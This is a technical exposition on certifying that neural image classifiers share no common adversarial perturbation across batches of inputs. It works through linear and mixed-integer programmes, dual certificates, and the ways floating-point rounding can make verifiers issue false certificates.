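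In the earlier one-coordinate example, the margins are already linear, so the bounds can equal them. The programme gives $t^* = 0.5$ when the margins are $0.5 - \delta$ and $0.5 + \delta$, and $t^* = -0.5$ when both are $0.5 - \delta$. It therefore distinguishes two cases that per-input verification cannot.

Adding an input to the set adds a constraint, so it can never lower $t^*$. The test also applies to any subset of a batch, which is how Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) state it in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. Smaller subsets are harder to certify because they contain fewer inputs that could still be classified correctly under a given perturbation.

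### The small network, solved by hand

The two-input network with score $p + \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$ has inputs $x_1 = (0.2,\, 0)$ and $x_2 = (-0.2,\, 0)$ and radius 1. With slope $\alpha = 0$ in the lower line of the ReLU, its bounds are

$$g_1(\delta) = 0.2 + \delta_1, \qquad g_2(\delta) = -0.05 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14 \delta_2 .$$

Their separate minima are $-0.8$ and $-1.3$, so the best per-input bound is $-0.8$. The linear programme is

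$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise} \quad & t \\ \text{subject to} \quad & -1 \le \delta_1 \le 1, \quad -1 \le \delta_2 \le 1, \\ & 0.2 + \delta_1 \le t, \\ & -0.05 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14 \delta_2 \le t. \end{aligned}$$

Lowering $\delta_1$ reduces $g_1$ and raises $g_2$ by the same amount. For any fixed $\delta_2$, the larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, at $\delta_1 = -0.125 - \tfrac18 \delta_2$. Their common value there is

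$$0.075 - \tfrac18 \delta_2 ,$$

which is lowest at $\delta_2 = 1$. This gives $\delta_1 = -0.25$ and $t^* = -0.05$. The average of the two bounds confirms the result: $\delta_1$ cancels in it, leaving the same expression $0.075 - \tfrac18 \delta_2$, which is never below $-0.05$ in the ball.

Sharing the perturbation raises the bound from $-0.8$ to $-0.05$, because $g_1$ falls to $-0.8$ only at $\delta_1 = -1$, where $g_2$ is at least $0.7$.

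The value is still negative, so the programme does not certify the pair, although no common perturbation exists. The two true margins add up to $0.4$ everywhere, so the larger is always at least $0.2$, and both equal $0.2$ at $\delta = 0$. The correct minimum is therefore $0.2$, and the programme's value is $0.25$ too low. The error comes from the relaxed margin of $x_1$. At the solution $(-0.25,\, 1)$ the true margin is $0.45$, which includes $0.5$ from the ReLU, but the lower line with slope 0 omits that $0.5$. The bound for $x_2$ is exact there.

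The two regions where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are negative overlap in a triangle with corners $(-0.2,\, 0.6)$, $(-0.2,\, 1)$ and $(-0.3,\, 1)$. Its area is $0.02$, and the whole ball, here a square, has an area of 4. So the bounds exclude 99.5% of the possible perturbations, but a proof has to exclude all of them.

Now move the inputs slightly further from the decision boundary, to $x_1 = (0.3,\, 0)$ and $x_2 = (-0.3,\, 0)$. Both constants rise by $0.1$:

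$$g_1(\delta) = 0.3 + \delta_1, \qquad g_2(\delta) = 0.05 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14 \delta_2 .$$

The solution is again $\delta = (-0.25,\, 1)$, and the optimal value is now $t^* = 0.05$. This proves that no $\delta$ in the ball makes the network misclassify both inputs. The two regions no longer overlap. Even at $\delta_2 = 1$, where they come closest, $g_1$ is negative only for $\delta_1 < -0.3$ and $g_2$ only for $\delta_1 > -0.2$.

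Each input still has its own adversarial perturbations. Adding $(-0.4,\, 0)$ makes the network misclassify $x_1$, and adding $(0.4,\, 0)$ makes it misclassify $x_2$. The best per-input bound is $-0.7$, which is the true lowest margin of $x_1$, so a complete per-input verifier could not have certified the pair either.

The same calculation works for any distance $c$ of the inputs from the boundary and any radius $\varepsilon$. It gives

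$$t^* = c - \tfrac14 \varepsilon, \qquad \text{best per-input bound} = c - \varepsilon .$$

For the original inputs, with $c = 0.2$, the programme can rule out a common perturbation up to radius $0.8$, whereas per-input verification can do so only up to $0.2$. The pair actually has no common perturbation at any radius.

### The same programme on real images

Banerjee and Singh ran a comparable test on four small convolutional networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using one pair of randomly chosen images per network. For each dataset, one network was trained on attacked images and the other with a method designed to make its robustness easier to prove. They first tuned the slopes for each image separately to give per-input verification its best chance, but it failed on all four pairs.

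They then put the tuned bounds into the linear programme, and $t^*$ was still negative for all four. On the MNIST network with the second kind of training, at radius 0.12, the programme raised the value from $-0.2$ to $-0.05$. Banerjee and Singh certified all four pairs at the same radii once they had tuned the slopes of both executions together, so the bounds caused these failures. Four pairs are too few to show how often the programme fails in general.

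## What does the optimal value prove, and what does it leave open?

When $t^*$ is positive, every $\delta$ in the ball leaves at least one input with a margin of $t^*$ or more. This is slightly stronger than showing that no common perturbation exists, because it also gives a lower bound on that input's margin. For the pair of inputs $0.3$ from the boundary, where $t^* = 0.05$, at least one of the two margins is always $0.05$ or higher. We cannot tell from $t^*$ alone which inputs keep a positive margin, or how many do.

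$t^*$ is measured in the same units as the class scores. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every score, every margin and $t^*$ without changing the network's predictions. So a $t^*$ of $0.05$ is not a probability or a share of inputs, and comparing $t^*$ between two networks means little.

If $t^*$ is exactly zero, the result depends on how ties are counted. With slope 0 and radius 1, inputs $0.25$ from the boundary give $t^* = 0$ at $\delta^* = (-0.25,\, 1)$, where both bounds are zero. This proves that the inputs share no adversarial perturbation if a tie counts as correct. If a tie counts as an error, the proof fails because the bounds do not rule out a tie for both inputs at $\delta^*$, even though the true margin of $x_1$ there is $0.5$. The toy network answers A at a score of zero, so a tie is correct for $x_1$ and wrong for $x_2$.

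### A negative value gives a candidate

A negative $t^*$ alone proves nothing about the network. But the solver also returns the minimiser $\delta^*$, which makes every bound negative, so it is a natural candidate for a common perturbation. Testing it takes one run of the network per input. If every answer is wrong, $\delta^*$ is a common perturbation, and the claim that the inputs share none is false. If any answer is right, $\delta^*$ is not a common perturbation, but another may still exist.

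The small network produces a spurious candidate when the inputs are $x_1 = (0.1,\, 0)$ and $x_2 = (-0.1,\, 0)$, the radius is 1 and the slope is $\alpha = \tfrac12$. The bounds are then

$$g_1(\delta) = 0.1 + \delta_1 + \tfrac14 \delta_2, \qquad g_2(\delta) = -0.15 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14 \delta_2 .$$

They add up to $-0.05$ for every $\delta$, so the larger one is never below $-0.025$. Both equal $-0.025$ at $\delta = (-0.125,\, 0)$, so $t^* = -0.025$. The true margins at this point are $-0.025$ for $x_1$ and $0.225$ for $x_2$, so the perturbation makes the network misclassify the first input but not the second.

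Every point of the ball with $\delta_1 + \tfrac14\delta_2 = -0.125$ is also a minimiser, and the choice among them depends on the solver's algorithm. The network behaves differently at different minimisers:

| Minimiser $\delta$ | True margin of $x_1$ | True margin of $x_2$ | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.125,\, -1)$ | $0.225$ | $-0.025$ | $x_2$ |
| $(-0.125,\, 0)$ | $-0.025$ | $0.225$ | $x_1$ |
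| $(-0.25,\, 0.5)$ | $0.1$ | $0.1$ | neither |
| $(-0.375,\, 1)$ | $0.225$ | $-0.025$ | $x_2$ |

A failed candidate still gives an upper limit on $v$, the true minimum over $\delta$ of the largest margin, because the largest margin at any particular $\delta$ is at least $v$. The lower limit is $t^*$. Together with $t^*$, the candidate $(-0.125,\, 0)$ shows that $v$ is between $-0.025$ and $0.225$. The candidate $(-0.25,\, 0.5)$ lowers the upper limit to $0.1$. This is the exact value of $v$, because the two true margins always add up to $0.2$, so the larger one is at least $0.1$.

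The candidate can also fail when a common perturbation does exist. Take the inputs $(0.7,\, 0)$ and $(0.6,\, 0)$, both in class A, with slope 0. Their bounds are $0.7 + \delta_1$ and $0.6 + \delta_1$, so $t^* = -0.3$ at $\delta_1 = -1$, whatever $\delta_2$ is. If the solver returns $(-1,\, 1)$, the true margins are $0.2$ and $0.1$, and the network still classifies both inputs correctly. At $(-1,\, 0)$ the margins are $-0.3$ and $-0.4$, and it misclassifies both. The relaxed bounds do not contain $\delta_2$, so both points are optimal and the solver may return either. An attack that starts from $\delta^*$ and follows the real network's gradients may find a common perturbation, and splitting the problem into cases can settle whether one exists.

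### How far the value can be from the truth

The error in $t^*$ is at most the largest error in the bounds. Suppose that for some number $\eta$, every bound is within $\eta$ of its margin throughout the ball:

$$m_i(\delta) - \eta \ \le\ g_i(\delta) \ \le\ m_i(\delta) \qquad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Fix a $\delta$ and let $i$ be the input with the largest margin there. Its bound is at least that margin minus $\eta$, so the largest bound is too. The largest bound also cannot exceed the largest margin. Both inequalities hold for every $\delta$, so they survive when we take the minimum over the ball:

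$$v - \eta \ \le\ t^* \ \le\ v .$$

If $v \ge \eta$, the programme is therefore certain to succeed. If $t^* < -\eta$, a common perturbation is certain to exist, and $\delta^*$ is one, because every margin there satisfies

$$m_i(\delta^*) \ \le\ g_i(\delta^*) + \eta \ \le\ t^* + \eta \ <\ 0 .$$

Only values of $t^*$ from $-\eta$ up to just below zero leave the question open.

Finding the smallest valid $\eta$ is as hard as verifying the network, but any larger number is also valid. The backward procedure that gives the lower bound $g_i(\delta)$ on the margin also gives a linear upper bound $h_i(\delta)$ if we swap the upper and lower lines. The difference $h_i - g_i$ is linear, so its largest value over the ball is its constant term plus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The largest such value over all the inputs is a valid $\eta$.

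In the example with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the upper bound on the margin of $x_1$ is $0.1 + \delta_1 + \tfrac14(\delta_2 + 1)$. It exceeds $g_1$ by $0.25$ everywhere, and the same holds for $x_2$, so $\eta = 0.25$. The actual error of $t^*$ is $0.125$, half of $\eta$. The value $-0.025$ is in the undecided range, so the candidate needed testing.

With slope 0, the gap for inputs in class A reaches $0.5$. For the inputs $(0.2,\, 0)$ and $(0.3,\, 0)$, the programme gives $t^* = -0.7$. This is below $-0.5$, so every minimiser is a real common perturbation, and there is no need to run the network to check. In a deep network, the undecided range can be wide.

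### The multipliers are a certificate

A linear-programming solver returns $t^*$, $\delta^*$ and a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each bound. A reader can use these numbers to check the result without trusting the solver.

They come from the Lagrangian dual of the programme, which Banerjee and Singh derive as follows. Multiply each constraint $g_i(\delta) - t \le 0$ by a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and add it to the objective:

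$$t + \sum_i \lambda_i \bigl( g_i(\delta) - t \bigr) \ =\ \Bigl( 1 - \sum_i \lambda_i \Bigr) t + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\delta) .$$

If $\delta$ and $t$ satisfy the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative, so the expression is at most $t$. Its minimum over all $\delta$ in the ball and all real $t$ is therefore at most $t^*$. Because $t$ can be any real number, this minimum is $-\infty$ unless the coefficient of $t$ is zero. The weights must therefore sum to 1, and $t$ drops out of the expression.

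What remains is the minimum of a weighted average of the bounds. The average is a linear function with coefficients $\sum_i \lambda_i a_i$ and constant $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$, where $b_i$ is the value of the $i$-th bound at $\delta = 0$. Its minimum over the ball has the same form as for a single bound:

$$G(\lambda) \ =\ \sum_i \lambda_i b_i \ -\ \varepsilon\, \Bigl\| \sum_i \lambda_i a_i \Bigr\|_1 .$$

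For a linear programme of this kind, the largest value of $G$ over all valid weights is exactly $t^*$. The proof of robustness does not need that fact, nor the best weights. For any valid $\lambda$ and any $\delta$ in the ball,

$$\max_i m_i(\delta) \ \ge\ \max_i g_i(\delta) \ \ge\ \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\delta) \ \ge\ G(\lambda),$$

because the largest of several numbers is at least any weighted average of them. If $G(\lambda) \ge 0$, no common perturbation exists. It does not matter whether the weights came from a solver, from a gradient method that stopped early or from a guess. Banerjee and Singh rely on this when they adjust the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps, which need not reach the maximum.

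For the inputs $0.3$ from the boundary with slope 0, the bounds have coefficients $(1,\, 0)$ and $(-1,\, -\tfrac14)$ and constants $0.3$ and $0.05$. Equal weights give a constant of $0.175$ and coefficients $(0,\, -\tfrac18)$, so

$$G(\tfrac12, \tfrac12) = 0.175 - 0.125 = 0.05 ,$$

which equals $t^*$. The weights $0.52$ and $0.48$ give $0.02$, which is lower but still a proof. Any weight on $x_1$ from $0.48$ to $0.53$ works. Putting all the weight on one input gives that input's separate minimum, here $-0.7$ for $x_1$, so per-input verification is the special case in which one multiplier is 1.

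For 20 MNIST images the certificate consists of 20 multipliers, and checking it takes about 15,700 multiplications and a sum of absolute values. A reader can measure the solver's remaining error in the same way. Any $\delta$ in the ball and any valid $\lambda$ satisfy

$$G(\lambda) \ \le\ t^* \ \le\ \max_i g_i(\delta),$$

so if the two outer numbers agree, both the $\delta$ and the $\lambda$ are optimal.

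An input whose multiplier is zero contributes nothing to $G(\lambda)$. The inputs with positive multipliers therefore have no common perturbation on their own, which is a stronger guarantee than the same claim about the full set. Suppose we add a third input $x_3 = (0.5,\, 0)$, in class A, to the pair whose inputs lie $0.3$ from the boundary. Its bound is $0.5 + \delta_1$, and $t^*$ rises from $0.05$ to $0.15$ with multipliers $0$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The proof now uses only $x_2$ and $x_3$. The input $x_1$ can still be part of a certificate, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ have one of their own with the lower value $0.05$.

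### The optimal value is not a safe radius

A certificate for radius $\varepsilon$ also covers every smaller ball, but it does not cover a larger one, however high $t^*$ is.

The formula for $G$ makes it tempting to extend the radius. With $\lambda$ and the bounds held constant, $G$ falls in a straight line as $\varepsilon$ grows and reaches zero at

$$\varepsilon_0 \ =\ \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i b_i}{\bigl\| \sum_i \lambda_i a_i \bigr\|_1} .$$

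For the inputs $0.3$ from the boundary, this gives $0.175 / 0.125 = 1.4$. But the bounds in this calculation hold only up to radius $1$. With bounds recomputed for each radius, the programme succeeds only up to $1.2$.

The shortcut certifies a false claim for some other inputs, such as $(-2.8,\, 0)$ and $(-2.7,\, 0)$, both in class B. Their bounds for radius 1 are $2.55 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14\delta_2$ and $2.45 - \delta_1 - \tfrac14\delta_2$. The larger bound is at least $0.05$ throughout the ball of radius 2, so the shortcut certifies that the inputs share no adversarial perturbation there. But $\delta = (2,\, 2)$ raises the scores to $0.2$ and $0.3$, and the network classifies both inputs as A.

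The shortcut is safe in the other direction. The inputs $0.2$ from the boundary fail at radius 1, with $t^* = -0.05$, but equal weights give $\varepsilon_0 = 0.075 / 0.125 = 0.6$. Because this is below 1, the failed run already proves that the pair has no common adversarial perturbation of radius $0.6$. Recomputing the bounds raises the provable radius to $0.8$.

### Rounding in the solver

All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Double-precision floating point keeps 53 binary digits, so each operation can be wrong by about one part in $10^{16}$. Single precision, in which most networks run, keeps 24 and can be wrong by about 6 parts in $10^{8}$. Rounding can affect the solver, the linear bounds and the network itself, and correcting for it in one does not protect the others.

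*Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) gives an example with small integer coefficients on which many leading mixed-integer solvers returned wrong solutions because of the floating-point linear programming inside them. Its remedy is to compute a rigorous bound from the solver's approximate multipliers. The method measures how far the multipliers are from satisfying the dual equations and subtracts the largest error this discrepancy could cause, given limits on the variables. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* presents a more general bound by Jansson, also from 2004, which is the same as Neumaier and Shcherbina's when every variable has finite limits.

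The function $G$ is already a bound of this type. The limits are $-\varepsilon \le \delta_k \le \varepsilon$, the discrepancy is the vector $\sum_i \lambda_i a_i$, and the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute values. The checker only has to set to zero any multiplier that rounding has made slightly negative. The multipliers need not sum to exactly 1, because if they sum to some $s > 0$, the same formula gives a lower bound on $s\,t^*$, which has the same sign as $t^*$. The repair is harder for general linear programmes. The method in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* uses a projection and a shift to make approximate dual solutions satisfy every constraint exactly, which is faster than solving a sequence of programmes exactly.

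The checker then has to evaluate $G$ without overestimating it. It can round the sum of the constants down and the penalty up, or it can use exact fractions, since every floating-point number is a fraction. For 20 MNIST images in double precision, ordinary rounding error is at most about one part in $10^{13}$ of the combined size of the terms, so rounding at this stage matters only if $G(\lambda)$ is very close to zero.

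Mistakes in the formula are a larger danger. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in two formulas of the 2004 paper after their own optimisation software produced contradictions. Dozens of later works had cited the paper without reporting the errors. On a small portfolio problem with a true minimum of $-18{,}000$, the published scheme returned a lower bound of about $-3{,}023$, which is invalid because it is above the minimum. The corrected scheme returned about $-18{,}963$. Part of the confusion arises because solvers report multipliers with different signs. Sign errors are easy to catch for a common perturbation, because a checker can reject any set of weights that is mostly negative and compute $G$ directly from the definition.

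*AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) obtains certified lower bounds from floating-point dual vectors and subtracts a penalty for errors in the stored coefficients, which in its problems are at most $10^{-12}$. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) analyses how rounding affects the reduced costs, which a simplex solver uses to check whether its solution is optimal. For a given basis (the set of variables that determines the current solution), the error in the reduced costs shrinks in proportion to the unit of rounding. Higher precision can therefore help confirm that a solution is optimal, but a robustness certificate needs only a $\lambda$ with $G(\lambda) \ge 0$.

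### Rounding in the bounds

Even an exact evaluation of $G$ does not guarantee a valid certificate if the coefficients are wrong. The vectors $a_i$ and constants $b_i$ come from many rounded operations, and rounding may push a bound slightly above the margin it should stay below. If no bound exceeds its margin by more than $\beta$ anywhere in the ball, then $g_i - \beta$ is a valid bound for every $i$, and the certificate needs $G(\lambda) \ge \beta$ instead of $G(\lambda) \ge 0$.

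Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also show that an exact solver is not enough for a mixed-integer verifier unless the calculation that sets up its problem is exact too. Some verifiers do account for their own rounding. For example, the ERAN toolbox's implementation of DeepPoly keeps separate lower and upper roundings of its internal numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN among the many verifiers that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. α,β-CROWN builds on auto_LiRPA, the library that supplies the bounds in the main experiments on common perturbations.

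The worst errors come from adding numbers of very different size. In double precision, $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) builds a small network around this effect, with a unit that computes $\omega + 1 - \omega$ for a huge weight $\omega$. The network was tested on MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, with 500 random values of another parameter and 17 values of $\omega$ from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$. An adversarial input existed every time, but MIPVerify always reported that there was none, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. Spreading the large weight over 20 or 50 layers made it less conspicuous, and the attack still worked in nearly all cases.

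MIPVerify passes the network's weights to the solver as part of the problem. The linear programme for common perturbations receives only the finished bounds, so a network of this kind would cause errors earlier, during bound propagation, and no check on $\lambda$ would reveal them.

Looseness protects bound-propagation verifiers to some extent. Jia and Rinard changed the brightness of images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the altered ones, because its relaxation loosened the bounds by more than the remaining margin. This protection disappears if the attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard also built a network with random weights and carefully chosen biases, whose last hidden unit stays off by the smallest possible amount. CROWN proved it robust around the chosen input, but they found adversarial inputs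 for all five implementations they tried.

Tracking rounding loses few certificates in double precision but can lose almost all of them in single precision. Murray tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on five image classifiers. Its double-precision analysis lost no certificates compared with exact arithmetic. On a CIFAR-10 network, the double-precision analysis verified 41.26% of test images as correctly classified and robust, but the single-precision analysis verified only 0.02%. The single-precision figure was also 0.02% or less on three of the other networks, but it was 90.46% on MNIST.

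### Rounding in the network

Even exact bounds describe a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after each operation, so its answers can depend on the order in which a processor adds the terms. Jia and Rinard tested five standard ways of computing the convolutions of the same networks on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, 320 cases in total. Starting from images that MIPVerify could only just prove robust, they found misclassified images inside the certified ball in 82 cases. An image misclassified by one implementation could be classified correctly by another.

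Murray showed that this can happen even when the verifier makes no rounding errors. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions and uses a deliberately pessimistic bound on how fast the margin can change with the Euclidean length of the perturbation. It still issued false certificates for three networks built in the ordinary way, but Murray found these only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search around the certified test images at the usual radii found none.

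Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit of the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. For similarly altered networks, it refuted 2.5% of the certificates on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The risk of a false certificate is therefore small for an ordinary network, but someone who supplies the weights can make it large.

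The $\eta$ argument can also be extended to the deployed network. If rounding never changes a margin by more than $D$ anywhere in the ball, the certificate needs $G(\lambda) \ge \beta + D$, or a strict inequality if ties count as errors. Murray's own certifier similarly subtracts a proven bound on the rounding error from the margin. A fixed safety threshold, such as accepting only values above $10^{-4}$, does not replace such a bound. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can rescale the scores, which enlarges the certified value and the rounding error together. They also reject verifying at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and claiming robustness only for $0.09999$, because nothing guarantees that the errors are smaller than that difference.

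The sum $x_i + \delta$ is also rounded, and the rounding depends on $x_i$, so two images that receive the same $\delta$ can end up with slightly different changes. For pixel values between 0 and 1 in single precision, the actual change to each pixel differs from the intended one by at most about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. This can lower the $i$-th bound by at most $3 \times 10^{-8}\,\|a_i\|_1$. A careful certificate would use bounds computed for a ball just large enough to contain the rounded changes, and would subtract this amount from them too.

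A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, with its floating-point operations as written. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems. ESBMC, used without added models of the mathematical library functions, gave no wrong answers, but it settled 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC settled 371 correctly and wrongly reported a violation in 121. In every configuration, PeSCo reported at least ten false properties as true.

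## What changes with many classes, or when only some inputs fail?

A digit classifier has nine wrong classes for every image, and it misclassifies the image as soon as any one of them overtakes the right class. The verifier therefore supplies one linear lower bound for each input $i$ and each wrong class $j$:

$$g_{ij}(\delta) \ =\ a_{ij} \cdot \delta + b_{ij} \ \le\ f_{y_i}(x_i + \delta) - f_j(x_i + \delta) .$$

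The bounds prove that the network classifies $x_i + \delta$ correctly only if all nine are non-negative, so the smallest of them decides. To rule out a common perturbation we now need

$$t^* \ =\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \max_{1 \le i \le n}\ \min_{j \ne y_i}\ g_{ij}(\delta) \ \ge\ 0 .$$

A single linear programme cannot handle the inner minimum, because its constraints can only describe convex sets. With one wrong class, the perturbations under which the bound for $x_i$ is negative fill the part of the cube on one side of a hyperplane, which is convex. With nine wrong classes, they fill the union of nine such parts, which is usually not convex.

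### One programme for each choice of wrong classes

A case with one coordinate and three classes shows the difficulty. Let $\delta$ range from $-1$ to $1$, let $x_1$ belong to class A, and suppose that the bounds equal the true margins:

$$g_{1B}(\delta) = 0.5 - \delta, \qquad g_{1C}(\delta) = 0.5 + \delta .$$

The network outputs B when $\delta$ is above $0.5$ and C when it is below $-0.5$. Perturbations of $0.8$ and $-0.8$ both cause a misclassification, but their midpoint, $0$, does not.

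Putting both bounds into the linear programme, each constrained to be at most $t$, would certify false claims, because the attacker would have to push A below B and C at the same time. For $x_1$ alone, this programme returns $t = 0.5$ at $\delta = 0$, which would wrongly certify that the input withstands every perturbation in the ball, even though $\delta = 1$ changes the answer to B.

A correct method solves the programme once for every way of choosing one wrong class $j_i$ per input, using only the bounds $g_{i j_i}$. Banerjee and Singh prove that no common perturbation exists exactly when the value is non-negative for every choice. They state this for the true margins, but the argument also works for the bounds. If some $\delta$ makes at least one bound negative for every input, then choosing a class with a negative bound for each input gives a programme with a negative value. Conversely,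 if any choice gives a negative value, some $\delta$ makes at least one bound negative for every input. The smallest of all the values is $t^*$.

Now add a second input of class A, with $g_{2B}(\delta) = 0.7 + \delta$ and $g_{2C}(\delta) = 1.2 - \delta$. There are four choices:

| Wrong class for $x_1$ | Wrong class for $x_2$ | Optimal value | Minimiser $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | $0.6$ | $-0.1$ |
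| B | C | $0.2$ | $1$ |
| C | B | $-0.3$ | $-1$ |
| C | C | $0.85$ | $0.35$ |

Three of the four values are positive, but the pair still has a common perturbation. At $\delta = -1$, the network classifies $x_1$ as C and $x_2$ as B.

With ten classes, a pair of images requires at most 81 programmes, one for each choice of wrong classes. For 20 images there are $9^{20}$ choices, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, and a computer solving a million programmes per second would take about 385,000 years to go through them. Many can be skipped, because a wrong class can be dropped for an input if its bound stays non-negative throughout the ball, as C's does for $x_2$ above. If two wrong classes remain for each of the 20 images, about a million programmes are left.

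Attacks with a fixed target are much easier to rule out. Suppose the attacker wants the network to assign every input to one class $c$, as with a typical backdoor trigger. For each input from another class, the score of $c$ must then exceed that of the correct class, so only the bounds $g_{ic}$ matter and one linear programme suffices. Ten programmes cover all ten possible targets, but not an attacker who accepts any wrong answers, because a single $\delta$ may then send different images to different classes.

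### Counting failures with yes-or-no variables

Even a complete answer for all $9^{20}$ choices would guarantee only one correct image in 20. Zeng and colleagues bound the worst-case accuracy instead, by minimising the share of inputs that the linear bounds certify under a shared perturbation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\Bigl[\, \min_{j \ne y_i} g_{ij}(\delta) > 0 \,\Bigr] ,$$

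where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and as 0 otherwise. Since the bounds never exceed the margins, the result never exceeds the true worst-case accuracy. Their Theorem 1 turns the problem into a mixed-integer programme:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \tfrac1n \textstyle\sum_i q_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & -\tau (1 - q_i) \ \le\ \textstyle\sum_{j} s_{ij}\, g_{ij}(\delta) \ \le\ \tau q_i && \text{for every } i, \\
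& s_{ij}\, g_{ij}(\delta) - \tau (1 - s_{ij}) \ \le\ g_{ik}(\delta) && \text{for every } i \text{ and all wrong classes } j \ne k, \\
& \textstyle\sum_j s_{ij} = 1 && \text{for every } i, \\
& q_i,\, s_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The vector $\delta$ is the shared perturbation, as before, and all the other unknowns are either 0 or 1.

For each input $i$, exactly one variable $s_{ij}$ equals 1, and it marks the hardest wrong class, the one with the lowest bound at the current $\delta$. For that class, the constraint in the second line becomes $g_{ij}(\delta) \le g_{ik}(\delta)$ for every other wrong class $k$. For a class with $s_{ij} = 0$, the same constraint becomes $-\tau \le g_{ik}(\delta)$, which always holds if $\tau$ is large enough.

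The variable $q_i$ records whether the bounds certify input $i$. The sum in the first constraint contains only the bound for the hardest class, because every other term is multiplied by 0. If that bound is positive, the right-hand inequality forces $q_i$ to be 1. If it is negative, the left-hand inequality forces $q_i$ to be 0. If it is zero, both values are allowed and minimising gives 0, so a tie counts as an error. The left-hand inequality could be removed without changing the optimal value, since minimising already sets $q_i$ to 0 whenever the constraints allow it.

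In the two-input example with $\delta = 0.8$, the bounds for $x_1$ are $-0.3$ against B and $1.3$ against C, so B is the hardest class and $q_1 = 0$. For $x_2$ they are $1.5$ and $0.4$, so C is the hardest class and $q_2 = 1$. The programme can reach a lower accuracy at $\delta = -1$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both 0, so the certified accuracy is zero.

The constant $\tau$ switches constraints off when they should not apply. It must be at least $\sum_j |g_{ij}(\delta)|$ for every input and every $\delta$ in the ball. The largest value over $i$ of

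$$\sum_j \bigl( |b_{ij}| + \varepsilon \|a_{ij}\|_1 \bigr)$$

is always sufficient and takes almost no time to compute. A smaller $\tau$ can make the result false, because it removes perturbations that the attacker is free to use. In the example, the required value is $2.5$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the constraints would forbid any $\delta$ below $-0.6$, and the programme would report that one of the two inputs always survives.

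As stated in the theorem, the constraints multiply $s_{ij}$ by a function of $\delta$, so they are not strictly linear. An extra real variable $w_i$ for each input removes the products. It satisfies

$$g_{ij}(\delta) - \tau (1 - s_{ij}) \ \le\ w_i \ \le\ g_{ij}(\delta) \qquad \text{for every } j .$$

The right-hand inequalities keep $w_i$ at or below every bound, and the left-hand inequality for the class with $s_{ij} = 1$ makes $w_i$ equal to that class's bound. So $w_i$ is the smallest of the bounds and can replace the sum in the first constraint.

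### The size of the programme

For 20 images in ten classes, the programme of Zeng and colleagues has 200 yes-or-no variables, made up of 20 variables $q_i$ and 180 variables $s_{ij}$. The exact encoding of a network with 3,000 ReLUs may need 60,000. With ten times as many ReLUs, the exact encoding may need 600,000, while the programme still needs 200 because the verifier replaces the hidden units with lines before the programme is set up. Only the choice of the hardest class and the final count remain discrete. A larger network takes longer to bound, and its bounds are often looser.

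The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the batch size, to 1,000 for 100 images and 10,000 for 1,000. Banerjee and Singh reduce this number by first removing every input that per-input verification proves safe. Such an input is correct under every $\delta$, so they add it back to the count at the end, and they prove that this loses no precision. In their tests on batches of 10 or 20 images, the programme of Zeng and colleagues took 0.9 to 3.5 seconds on average, including the time to compute the bounds, while per-input verification took 0.01 to 1.9 seconds.

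The programme also covers the original question, because a value of at least $1/n$ means that every shared perturbation leaves at least one input correctly classified. The variables $s_{ij}$ still range over all $9^{20}$ choices of wrong classes, but a solver can usually discard large groups of these choices at once. It lets some of the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear programme whose value is a lower limit for every choice in the group.

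If the solver runs out of time, it reports the best $\delta$ it has found and a lower limit on the optimal value, but only the lower limit is a certificate. Since the true optimum is a whole number of inputs divided by $n$, we can round the limit up to the next multiple of $1/n$. For example, a limit of $0.51$ on a batch of 20 proves that at least 11 answers, or 55%, are correct.

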